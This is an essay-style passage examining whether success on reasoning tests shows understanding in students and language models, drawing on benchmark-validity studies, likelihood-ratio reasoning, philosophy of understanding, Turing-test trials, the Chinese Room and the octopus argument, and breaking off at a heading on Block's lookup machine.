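# Does success on reasoning tests show understanding? Evidence from humans and language models

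## The question and the terms it needs

Schools and psychologists use reasoning tests to find out what people understand. AI developers now give many of the same tests to language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Suppose a student and a language model are both asked, "If one pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6, how long do they take together?" Both answer "2 hours", which is correct because the pipes together fill a third plus a sixth, or half, of the tank each hour. Most teachers would take the student's answer as a modest sign that she understands how rates combine. It is much less clear whether the model's identical answer is also a sign of understanding, and people who build and study these systems disagree about it.

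Understanding here means grasping how things depend on one another, in a way that lets a person explain, apply and adapt what they know. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of. A student who understands the problem can explain why the answer must be less than 3 hours, and can adapt her reasoning if the second pipe drains the tank instead of filling it.

### From a score to understanding

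The argument that credits the student runs like this:

1. The system scores high on the test.
2. Understanding explains the score better than anything else does.
3. So the system (probably) understands.

Doctors use the same form of argument to diagnose illnesses, and there is nothing wrong with it. But the second premise is a comparison, so it depends on what else could have produced the score. For a language model, there are three other serious explanations.

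The model may have memorised the item. Pipe problems with these very numbers appear in textbooks and on homework forums, and some of those pages may be in the text the model learned from, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may use a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on the test items without the capacity the test is meant to measure. Here, multiplying the two times, 3 and 6 hours, and dividing by their sum gives 18/9 = 2 hours. This recipe works for every pair of filling pipes, but if the 6-hour pipe is a drain, the right answer becomes 6 hours and the recipe still gives 2. The remaining possibility is that the model is good at producing text that convinces whoever marks it, with confident working that a hurried examiner accepts.

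That last rival explanation applies only when a marker can be persuaded, and many tests have no such marker. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). They found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, which gives no credit for a wrong answer, however fluent. Another language model did some of the judging in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human raters did some in 13.0%.

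Students also memorise, follow recipes and bluff, yet exams work tolerably well on them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts possible uses of it into valid and invalid, and *f\** is the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any *human* interpretation which agrees with *f\** on all of them must be *f\** itself. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept. This is an idealisation, since people can pass exams by cramming, but it describes what a good examiner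 aims for.

The guarantee carries over to a language model if all the model's possible misreadings are among the human ones. If a model can go wrong in ways no person would, it can pass the keystone and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme. Across seven models and 32 concepts, the models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed about 40% of the requests to produce an example. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better on these tasks. Even so, an exam that is a fair test for people relies on an assumption about how test-takers fail, and someone has to check that assumption for a model.

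### Performance, competence and validity

Several words in this debate are used loosely in everyday speech. An *inference* is any process, conscious or not, that takes a system from some information to a conclusion, as when a cyclist brakes on seeing a car's front wheels turn. *Reasoning* is narrower. It means producing or weighing reasons for a conclusion, as when the student argues that two pipes together must take less than 3 hours because the first alone would take 3.

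*Performance* is what a person or system does on a particular test under particular conditions, such as scoring 14 out of 20 without a calculator. *Competence* is the underlying capacity. Performance can reflect competence, but a person or system can also fail despite having it or succeed without it. For example, a student who knows how rates combine may still get a problem wrong because she misreads a 6 as a 9.

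The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics, where Chomsky (1965) used them to distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it cannot directly show that knowledge, and the linguist has to infer the rules the speaker has mastered. Chomsky mainly worried that performance hides competence. With language models, the opposite error, mistaking good performance for competence, is at least as likely. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. A child may fail a question about another person's mistaken belief only because the wording confuses her, whereas a model's correct answer to the same question can come from tracking the belief, from having seen the question before, or from surface cues.

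Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested the distinction in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models shuffled statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked, as a yes/no question, whether one end of the line was in front of the other. Each problem had a second version with the same content, in which some statements were reworded, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". A model meets the condition for competence only if it is right on both versions at every length of line. With 4 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, it got 77.5% of the original versions right, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored over 99% on each version for lines of up to 1,024 people when it wrote out intermediate steps at its highest effort setting. On a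 separate set of problems with 2,048 people and a different arrangement of statements, it scored 94.0% on the original wording but 65.0% on the equivalent one.

This is a severe standard. A person given a thousand shuffled sentences would also make mistakes, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what "in front of" means. Jiang and Zhai say that their paired answers cannot identify the cause of a failure, but the pairs do show that a single accuracy figure can hide a lot of instability. Some test makers now don't infer competence from scores at all. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats its scores only as observed performance, despite the word "understanding" in its title.

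*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. A test made up entirely of problems about two pipes filling a tank has little construct validity as a test of understanding rates, because the multiply-and-divide recipe solves every problem. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly. Researchers support an interpretation of such a test by ruling out rival interpretations one by one. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, test scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But ambition should correlate with social class and career aims, so if the scores are unrelated to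 both, the ambition interpretation becomes hard to maintain.

### How much a score is worth

A high score is evidence of understanding only to the extent that test-takers who understand are more likely to get one than those who don't. The following invented numbers illustrate the same logic.

Suppose that 100 of 200 systems understand how rates combine, so the prior probability of understanding (the probability before anyone sees a score) is 0.5. Of the 100 that understand, 90 pass the test. The other 100 systems rely on a shortcut. If most of the problems involve only pipes that fill a tank, the shortcut lets 60 of them pass. Then 90 of the 150 passing systems understand, so the probability that a passing system understands is 0.6, only slightly above the prior. If many of the problems also include drains that empty the tank, and only 10 of the shortcut users pass, then 90 of the 100 passing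 systems understand and the probability rises to 0.9.

Nothing about the systems that understand changed between the two tests. The ratio of the two pass rates did, from 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, and it does all the work:

odds of understanding after the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

When the ratio is 1, even a perfect score is worthless as evidence. Making the test longer need not help either, since whoever has the recipe will get twenty more filling-pipe questions right as easily as the first. And the starting point matters. A sceptic who begins at 0.1 instead of 0.5 ends up, after the better test, at 0.5 instead of 0.9. So two people can agree about a test, agree about the score, and still disagree about the model. (The example also treats understanding as all or nothing, which it probably isn't.)

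This is why the same answer, "2 hours", can support different conclusions about the student and the model. If the student has never seen the exam paper, she is unlikely to pass by memory alone. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model trained on the test items to a student who received the questions beforehand.

For real benchmarks, we usually don't know how often a test-taker without understanding would pass, and researchers often report results as though this problem did not exist. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that a good score on a mathematics benchmark is routinely presented as evidence of general mathematical ability. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and that evidence could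 be as slight as a remark that the design captured users' intentions better.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings of models should be similar to one another and less similar to rankings from tests of other abilities, such as knowledge. Often, though, rankings from tests of different abilities agreed about as strongly as rankings from tests of the same ability. This doesn't show that reasoning tests only measure knowledge. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, and Kearns found that the common factor that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Two distinct abilities that improve together would produce the same pattern. Still, a model's ranking on a reasoning test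 is weak evidence about its reasoning in particular.

Some non-sceptics share these doubts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defends the view that language models form abstractions based on meaning, but it also suggests that some well-known benchmarks may lack construct validity.

### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have more than a trillion of them. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No one labels anything as true or false at this stage.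 Developers then train the model on a smaller set of example instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

Developers next train the model on human approval. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of several answers they prefer, a second network learns to predict those judgements, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network rates highly. The method makes models more helpful and less offensive. It also rewards whatever else raters like, which is the basis for the worry about convincing text.

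Models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether code runs or a proof is correct. These checks give a cleaner signal than a person's approval. But a signal that depends only on the final answer rewards any right answer, even one the model reached by a shortcut.

The *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when they were shown examples of written-out working, or just told to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write such text without being told to. Researchers disagree about whether this text shows how the model reached its answer.

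### Why the question is open in 2026

In May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Nobody interviewed by Quanta Magazine denied that such models produce significant and correct results, but they disagreed about how the models do it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects "approximate retrieval" from the training text, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, so memorisation cannot explain this result, but approximate retrieval still could.

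A mathematician who can check a model's proof may not care whether the model understands it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who also studies how these models solve problems, said the question still matters because people want a system to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust it, and many of the tasks they want to trust it with have no proof to check.

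## What understanding is and which abilities would show it

Getting the right answer for the right reason is easiest to examine in mathematics, where a proof sets out the reasons line by line. Take the usual proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it:

1. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
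3. So a is even, because the square of an odd number is odd.
4. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even for the same reason.
5. Now 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts line 1. So there is no such fraction.

A student can memorize these lines and reproduce them correctly in an exam. To find out whether she understands them, a teacher might ask her to adapt the proof to √3. Line 2 becomes a² = 3b², so 3 divides a². Line 3 needs a new reason, because whether a number is odd or even doesn't determine whether 3 divides it. If 3 does not divide a number, the number leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and its square leaves a remainder of 1. So 3 divides a² only if it divides a. The rest of the proof works as before.

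Then the teacher asks about √4. Since √4 is 2, the argument must fail somewhere, and it fails at line 3. From a² = 4b² it follows that 4 divides a², but not that 4 divides a. For example, 4 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. A student who has only learned to swap one number for another will repeat line 3 without noticing the error and "prove" that √4 is irrational. Her answer about √3 might have looked nearly perfect, so the teacher learns more from the question about √4, much as with drains in the pipe problems.

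### Believing a proof and grasping it

Most philosophers accept that a student can know that √2 is irrational because a reliable teacher told her so. She can also know, on the teacher's word, that a five-line proof gives the reason. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, points out that she may still fail to see how the theorem depends on those lines. The teacher can tell her what follows from what at each step, and she can accept every statement on trust, but in Grimm's words, "one can pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". In his everyday example, a mechanic tells the owner of a 1991 Volkswagen that the gauges have stopped working because of the ignition switch. The owner has excellent reason to believe him but doesn't know how a switch could do that.

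According to a proposal that Grimm takes from the philosopher James Woodward, the owner lacks the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can anticipate what changing the second would do to the first.

The line between believing and grasping is not sharp, though. A reviewer objected to Grimm that the owner does understand a little, namely that the gauges would have worked with a good switch. Grimm was sympathetic to the objection. Sometimes a word from someone else is enough to produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a latecomer who explains himself by saying "traffic", and the listener understands at once because she already knows how traffic delays people. Likewise, a student who is comfortable with remainders may need only a hint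 to see why √3 is irrational.

### Truth, luck and knowledge

Linda Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin and Grimm, who have shaped the recent debate, agree that understanding involves seeing how things connect. They disagree about whether what a person understands has to be true, whether understanding can be gained by luck, and whether it is a kind of knowledge.

Kvanvig and Grimm both hold that understanding requires truth. In Grimm's example, a refrigerator short-circuits, and somebody unplugs it, fearing a fire. Someone else then finds it warm, sees the unplugged cord, and concludes that this is why it stopped. However satisfying that explanation feels, this second person does not understand why the refrigerator stopped.

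Elgin thinks a strict truth requirement would rule out much of science. Physicists treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, and biologists model populations as infinite to remove chance effects. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) also describes a model of a dripping tap that represents the water as a vertical line and leaves out gravity. The model explains why very different liquids have the same shape at the point where a drop breaks off. She claims that such falsehoods save effort and also reveal patterns that full detail would hide. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she still requires that the whole network of commitments be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence.

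Some philosophers defend a factive theory, on which understanding requires truth. According to Elgin, Michael Strevens holds that good models are inaccurate only about things that make no difference to the outcome. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin's arguments. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Unlike the person at the refrigerator, a physicist who knows that molecules are not spheres, and knows when treating them as spheres would mislead her, is not mistaken about anything that matters here.

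Philosophers disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. In Kvanvig's example, a reader happens to pick up an accurate account of why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, while nearly every other book within reach is full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, because she could so easily have picked up a different book. Kvanvig says she still understands it, because once her beliefs are true, understanding depends on how she fits them together. If he is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

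Grimm's answer depends on where the luck came in. If the author did no research and happened to guess right, the reader gains neither knowledge nor understanding. If the author is a real expert and only the choice of book was lucky, people tend to say the reader has both, though they hesitate about both if she has just read and believed twenty bad books on other subjects. Because people's judgements about knowledge and understanding match in these cases, Grimm concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge, with a richer sort of belief than mere assent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills take a middle position, holding that luck in finding a good source rules out knowledge but not understanding. Studies of people's judgements about such cases have given mixed results.

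This matters less for a proof than for history. A reader who finds the √2 proof in an unreliable book can check every line herself, after which the book's reliability no longer matters. The reader of the Comanche book cannot check its claims by reasoning alone. Language models learn from text of very mixed quality, so on Grimm's view their training could count against their understanding of history even where their answers are right. It is a much weaker objection to their understanding of a proof, if they can check the steps.

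### Hills's abilities

Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes more exactly what someone who understands can do, which she calls cognitive control. A person might accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasp how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right, the person must be able to work with that relationship. Hills lists six abilities, and the table below combines the two that concern altered cases in its last row.

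| Ability | With the square root proof | Does "Prove that √2 is irrational" sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See why a classmate's version of line 3 is sound | No |
| Explain in one's own words | Give the argument without the textbook's wording | Only if the marker refuses a recitation |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | See that if a and b must both be even, no fraction in lowest terms can work | Partly, but a reciter also writes the last line |
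| Give the reasons for the conclusion | Say what rules out a fraction | Yes, but memory is enough |
| Do the last two things in similar cases | Prove that √3 is irrational; say why the proof fails for 4 | No |

An ordinary exam question therefore tests abilities from the middle of the list, where a good memory helps most. A question marked only on its final answer, such as "Is √2 rational?", tests even less. It shows whether the student reached the right answer, but not whether she worked it out from the reasons. Most benchmarks for language models rely at least partly on this kind of marking.

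A teacher can often rely on such a small sample because the abilities tend to go together in people. This is another assumption to check before giving the same exam to a language model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared models' explanations with their actions on two engineering tasks, optimising compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) and choosing settings for machine learning. On the task where the models could observe little of what caused the outcome, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. On the task where the causes were easier to observe, the explanations did better than the actions by 30 points. The study covered only two tasks, and the margin of error on the combined 61-point swing runs from 33 to 91, but the result is a reason to test explaining and doing separately.

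### Is understanding an ability or something behind it?

Hills's list could be a definition of understanding or a list of its symptoms. Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument for treating abilities as basic in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule in one's head and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required consulting a further rule, the student would never reach line 1, so at some point she must know how to go on without consulting a rule.

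Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar position in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, someone watching the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 being written exclaims, "Now I can go on!" He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or had nothing in particular in mind. The formula might also occur to someone who has no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein concluded that "understands" is closely related in meaning to "can" and does not stand for any inner event.

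The trouble with this view is that understanding seems to cause the abilities rather than consist in them. Suppose one student handles 3 and 4 correctly because she sees that the contradiction depends on line 3, and that line 3 depends on a fact about squares. Another gives the same answers because her older sister told her what the teacher always asks. It is natural to say that the first student has something the second lacks, and that her abilities result from it. A defender of abilities can reply that a few more questions, about 6 or the cube root of 2, would separate the two students. This reply is much less clearly available in thought experiments about a system with a stored answer to every question anyone will ask. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, is that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too. To know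 that a traffic light is red, a driver must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. So having an ability cannot by itself distinguish understanding from knowledge.

Having the right inner representation is not enough for understanding, because a person must also be able to use it. This is a problem for those who look for what underlies the abilities and often say that understanding consists in having such a representation, something like a map of what depends on what. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to "add 2", writes the series correctly up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Giving him another formula does not help, because he can misapply that one as well. The same is true of any representation in the head. A student could have a perfect diagram of the proof in mind and be unable to do anything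 with it.

Grimm later proposed a kind of map that partly avoids this problem. Its points stand for quantities that can vary, so grasping it properly means being able to anticipate how a change at one point affects the others. But this builds the ability into the representation, which makes the two camps' views similar.

Others emphasize conscious insight. In *Recovering Understanding*, Zagzebski (2001) describes understanding as comprehending structures such as a car, a piece of music or a network of causes. In a passage that Grimm quotes, she also holds that nobody can understand without understanding that they understand. This view has some merit. People who sort chicks by sex may know which are male without being able to say how they know, but it would be odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they could say nothing about how its parts fit together. Still, being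 able to say how things fit together differs from having an inner experience of insight, and that experience is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The person at the refrigerator has it, as do many people who believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, until a psychologist such as Frank Keil examines what they know. The philosopher Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

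Fenoglio (2026) offers another reading of Wittgenstein in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that whether a system stands under the norms of a practice depends on its place among others who can challenge it and hold it to account, and not on any fact about the system in isolation. The account is designed so that no test result could establish this standing. Fenoglio uses it to explain why people remain responsible for a language model's output, and it may well be right about responsibility, but it is less help with the student. She is answerable to her teacher and classmates whether she understands the proof or has only memorised it, so her standing among them cannot be the difference between the two.

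If understanding is a set of abilities, a tester can stop once the subject succeeds on a wide enough range of tasks. On the representation view, that success is evidence of a hidden representation that causes it, and it makes sense to look for that representation directly if possible.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people are too quick to infer a grasp of reasons from clever behaviour. What they are usually seeing is what he called "competence without comprehension", an idea he developed at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). By competence he meant being able to do something well, whether or not one knows why it works. Natural selection favours creatures that do the right thing at the right time, and there is normally a good reason why the behaviour helps them. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain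 the behaviour even though the creature does not represent them, and neither does anyone else until a biologist identifies them.

When an egg rolls out of the nest, a greylag goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back. This saves the egg, which would otherwise get cold and die. But Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if they took the egg away halfway through, the goose went on drawing her empty bill back to the nest. So the thought that the egg needs to be warm does not guide the movement once it has begun.

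Other nesting birds do better than the goose with the missing egg. A piping plover will drag a wing as if it were broken, which leads predators away from its eggs. In experiments published in 1991, Carolyn Ristau found that plovers watched the intruder while displaying and often came back to try again if the intruder did not follow. They also reacted more strongly to people who had earlier behaved threateningly near the nest. The plover is far from being able to explain the trick, but its display depends on much more of what determines success than the goose's behavior does.

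Dennett concluded that comprehension comes in degrees, with no sharp threshold, and consists of increasingly flexible competences. He distinguished creatures with fixed responses from those that learn by trial and error, those that can try out an action in their heads first, and those, mainly people, that also use words and other tools for thinking.

Critics can object that this changes the subject, because more competence is only more competence, just as more assent never added up to grasping. The square root proof makes this objection look weaker to me, or at least harder to apply. One student recites the proof, another adapts it to 3, and a third also finds the step that fails for 4. A fourth can explain why the method still works for 6, which is not prime. (If 6 divides a², then 2 and 3 both do, so both divide a.) Few teachers would want to say exactly which student is the first to understand.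 But each student responds to more of the reasons that make the proof work than the one before, and merely being able to recite longer proofs would not have that effect.

Training a language model resembles natural selection in the respect that matters to Dennett, because it keeps whatever adjustments improve the output, whether or not the model represents why they do. Training should therefore produce skilled behaviour in either case, so it is more informative to test how the behaviour changes when the reasons change.

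### Five things to look for

The philosophers above disagree about what understanding is, but their accounts point to much the same evidence. No item on this list is conclusive, and each is worth more on a case the test-taker has not met before. (Textbooks are fond of √3 and √4, so a language model may well have seen the answers to both.)

- Explanation: giving the reasons in one's own words and saying what each is for. Why does line 1 insist that a and b have no common factor? Because otherwise it would be no contradiction for both to be even.
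- Transfer: using the idea in a new case, such as the cube root of 2, where a³ = 2b³ again forces a and then b to be even.
- Coherence across uses: acting elsewhere on what one has said. A student who has proved that √2 is irrational should not then accept 99/70 as its exact value, close as it is. Some models that can define a concept but cannot use it fail here.
- Detection of error: finding the bad step in a "proof" that √4 is irrational, preferably without a warning that there is one.
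- Response to counterfactual change: saying what follows, and what does not, when a condition changes. With 8 in place of 2, line 3 fails, since 8 divides 4² = 16 but does not divide 4. It would be a mistake to conclude that √8 is rational. It equals 2√2, so it is irrational, and only this route to the result is closed.

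## Whether behaviour alone could prove understanding

An observer can watch a student or a model do all five of these things. If a system could do them all on any problem, would that prove that it understands? Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes two attitudes to the same question about intelligence. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which has a germ behind the symptoms. A boy who complains of symptoms and stays in bed may be faking to get out of school. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he is only pretending to be fluent, because talking like that is what fluency is.

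### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing held a view close to the second. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the rules, the machine tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the person tries to help the interrogator choose correctly. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

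Turing offered success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think in its own way and still be bad at sounding human. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to check would be to be that person. In practice, people credit one another with thought based on what they say and do, and his main argument was that it would be unfair to judge machines differently.

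Turing also compared the game to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. His imaginary examiner asks the author of a sonnet about "a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. As with the question about √4, the examiner changes a condition and asks what follows.

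The verdict depends heavily on who is judging, though, as Turing knew. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, trace the idea to a chess experiment in his 1948 report, where the judge and the human contestant were both to be "rather poor" players. Turing also observed in the report that people have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. He later said that the jury should not be experts on machines. An expert and a layperson could therefore read the same conversation and reach different verdicts, which is a problem if the verdict is supposed to settle whether the machine thinks.

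### A controlled trial

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The systems included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. Two of the language models played with and without a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

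| System | Judges chose the system as the human | Judges chose the real human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges cannot reliably pick out the human, and both models pass with the persona. Without it, both still meet Turing's figure of 70%, though he gave that as a prediction, not a pass mark. In earlier trials of the three-party game with older language models, judges detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

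The result shows that a language model can pass as a human stranger in a short chat. It is much weaker evidence of understanding, because few judges tested for it. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typo. The persona prompt told the model to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and not pretend to know much about the world. The last instruction was sensible, since judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were right unusually often. Some judges even took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

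Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model has to seem more human than an actual person each time. But judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, although it was not more human than the people it beat, so the judges were responding to something other than being human. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. Turing's rules allow a judge to spend the five minutes on a proof and its variations, which would reveal much more about understanding.

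### The Chinese Room

Better questions would not have satisfied the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols. The rules tell him, by the shapes alone, which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the strings coming in are questions, and the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. In later work Searle set out the argument in steps:

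1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He attributed its thinking to the causal powers of its biology, not to any program it runs.

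The argument rests mostly on premise 3, which the room is meant to support. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, like a processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

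This answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose that when asked his favourite drink, the man says coffee in English but produces symbols that mean green tea in Chinese, without knowing that he has done so. He now seems to have two largely separate sets of abilities, and his sincere report that he understands no Chinese comes from only one of them. Searle thought it absurd to credit the second set with understanding, and assuming that it understands would beg the question. But the man's ignorance doesn't show that it lacks understanding, just as the fact that no single neuron understands Chinese doesn't show that a Chinese speaker lacks it. The thought experiment therefore leaves premise 3 about as plausible as it was before.

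In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with a camera and arms, so its symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. Searle rightly pointed out that this adds a causal link to the world that no program has by itself, which is a concession that the program alone is not enough. He also argued that the link would not help, because the man in the room wouldn't know that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms. Here Searle again relies on what the man knows.

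Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so his argument does not depend on their quality. Anyone certain that programs cannot understand starts with odds of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Shieber dismisses Searle's argument as resting on an article of faith. Someone who merely finds premise 3 plausible will start with low odds, which test results can still change.

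### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about learning from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not what speakers meant by them.

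In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can give an acceptable reply by reusing praise it has seen B give before. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

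Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers, but current chatbots give sensible ones. That may be because the octopus saw only two islanders' messages, while language models are trained on camping guides, accounts of bear attacks and, by now, discussions of this example. Bender and Koller's claim is about what can be learned from form in principle, so the better answers don't refute it. But the octopus's failure is evidence for the claim only if some answer could be evidence against it.

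The argument looks strongest for words such as "coconut" and weakest for mathematics. Much of what there is to know about "even", "divides" and "common factor" lies in how they relate to one another, and text contains those relations. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of ordinary meaning also lies in such relations, noting that people use many words, such as "justice", that have no object to point at.

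Text also reflects the purposes people had in writing it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that a system that modelled those purposes could predict the text better. They mainly criticise the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". They say the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet that simple objective produced complicated minds. They exempt Searle, Bender and Koller from this criticism because those three say what they think is missing. Most models also no longer learn from form alone, since developers train them on human ratings, checked answers and often images. Bender and Koller allowed that text combined with something else could teach some meaning.

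### Block's lookup machine

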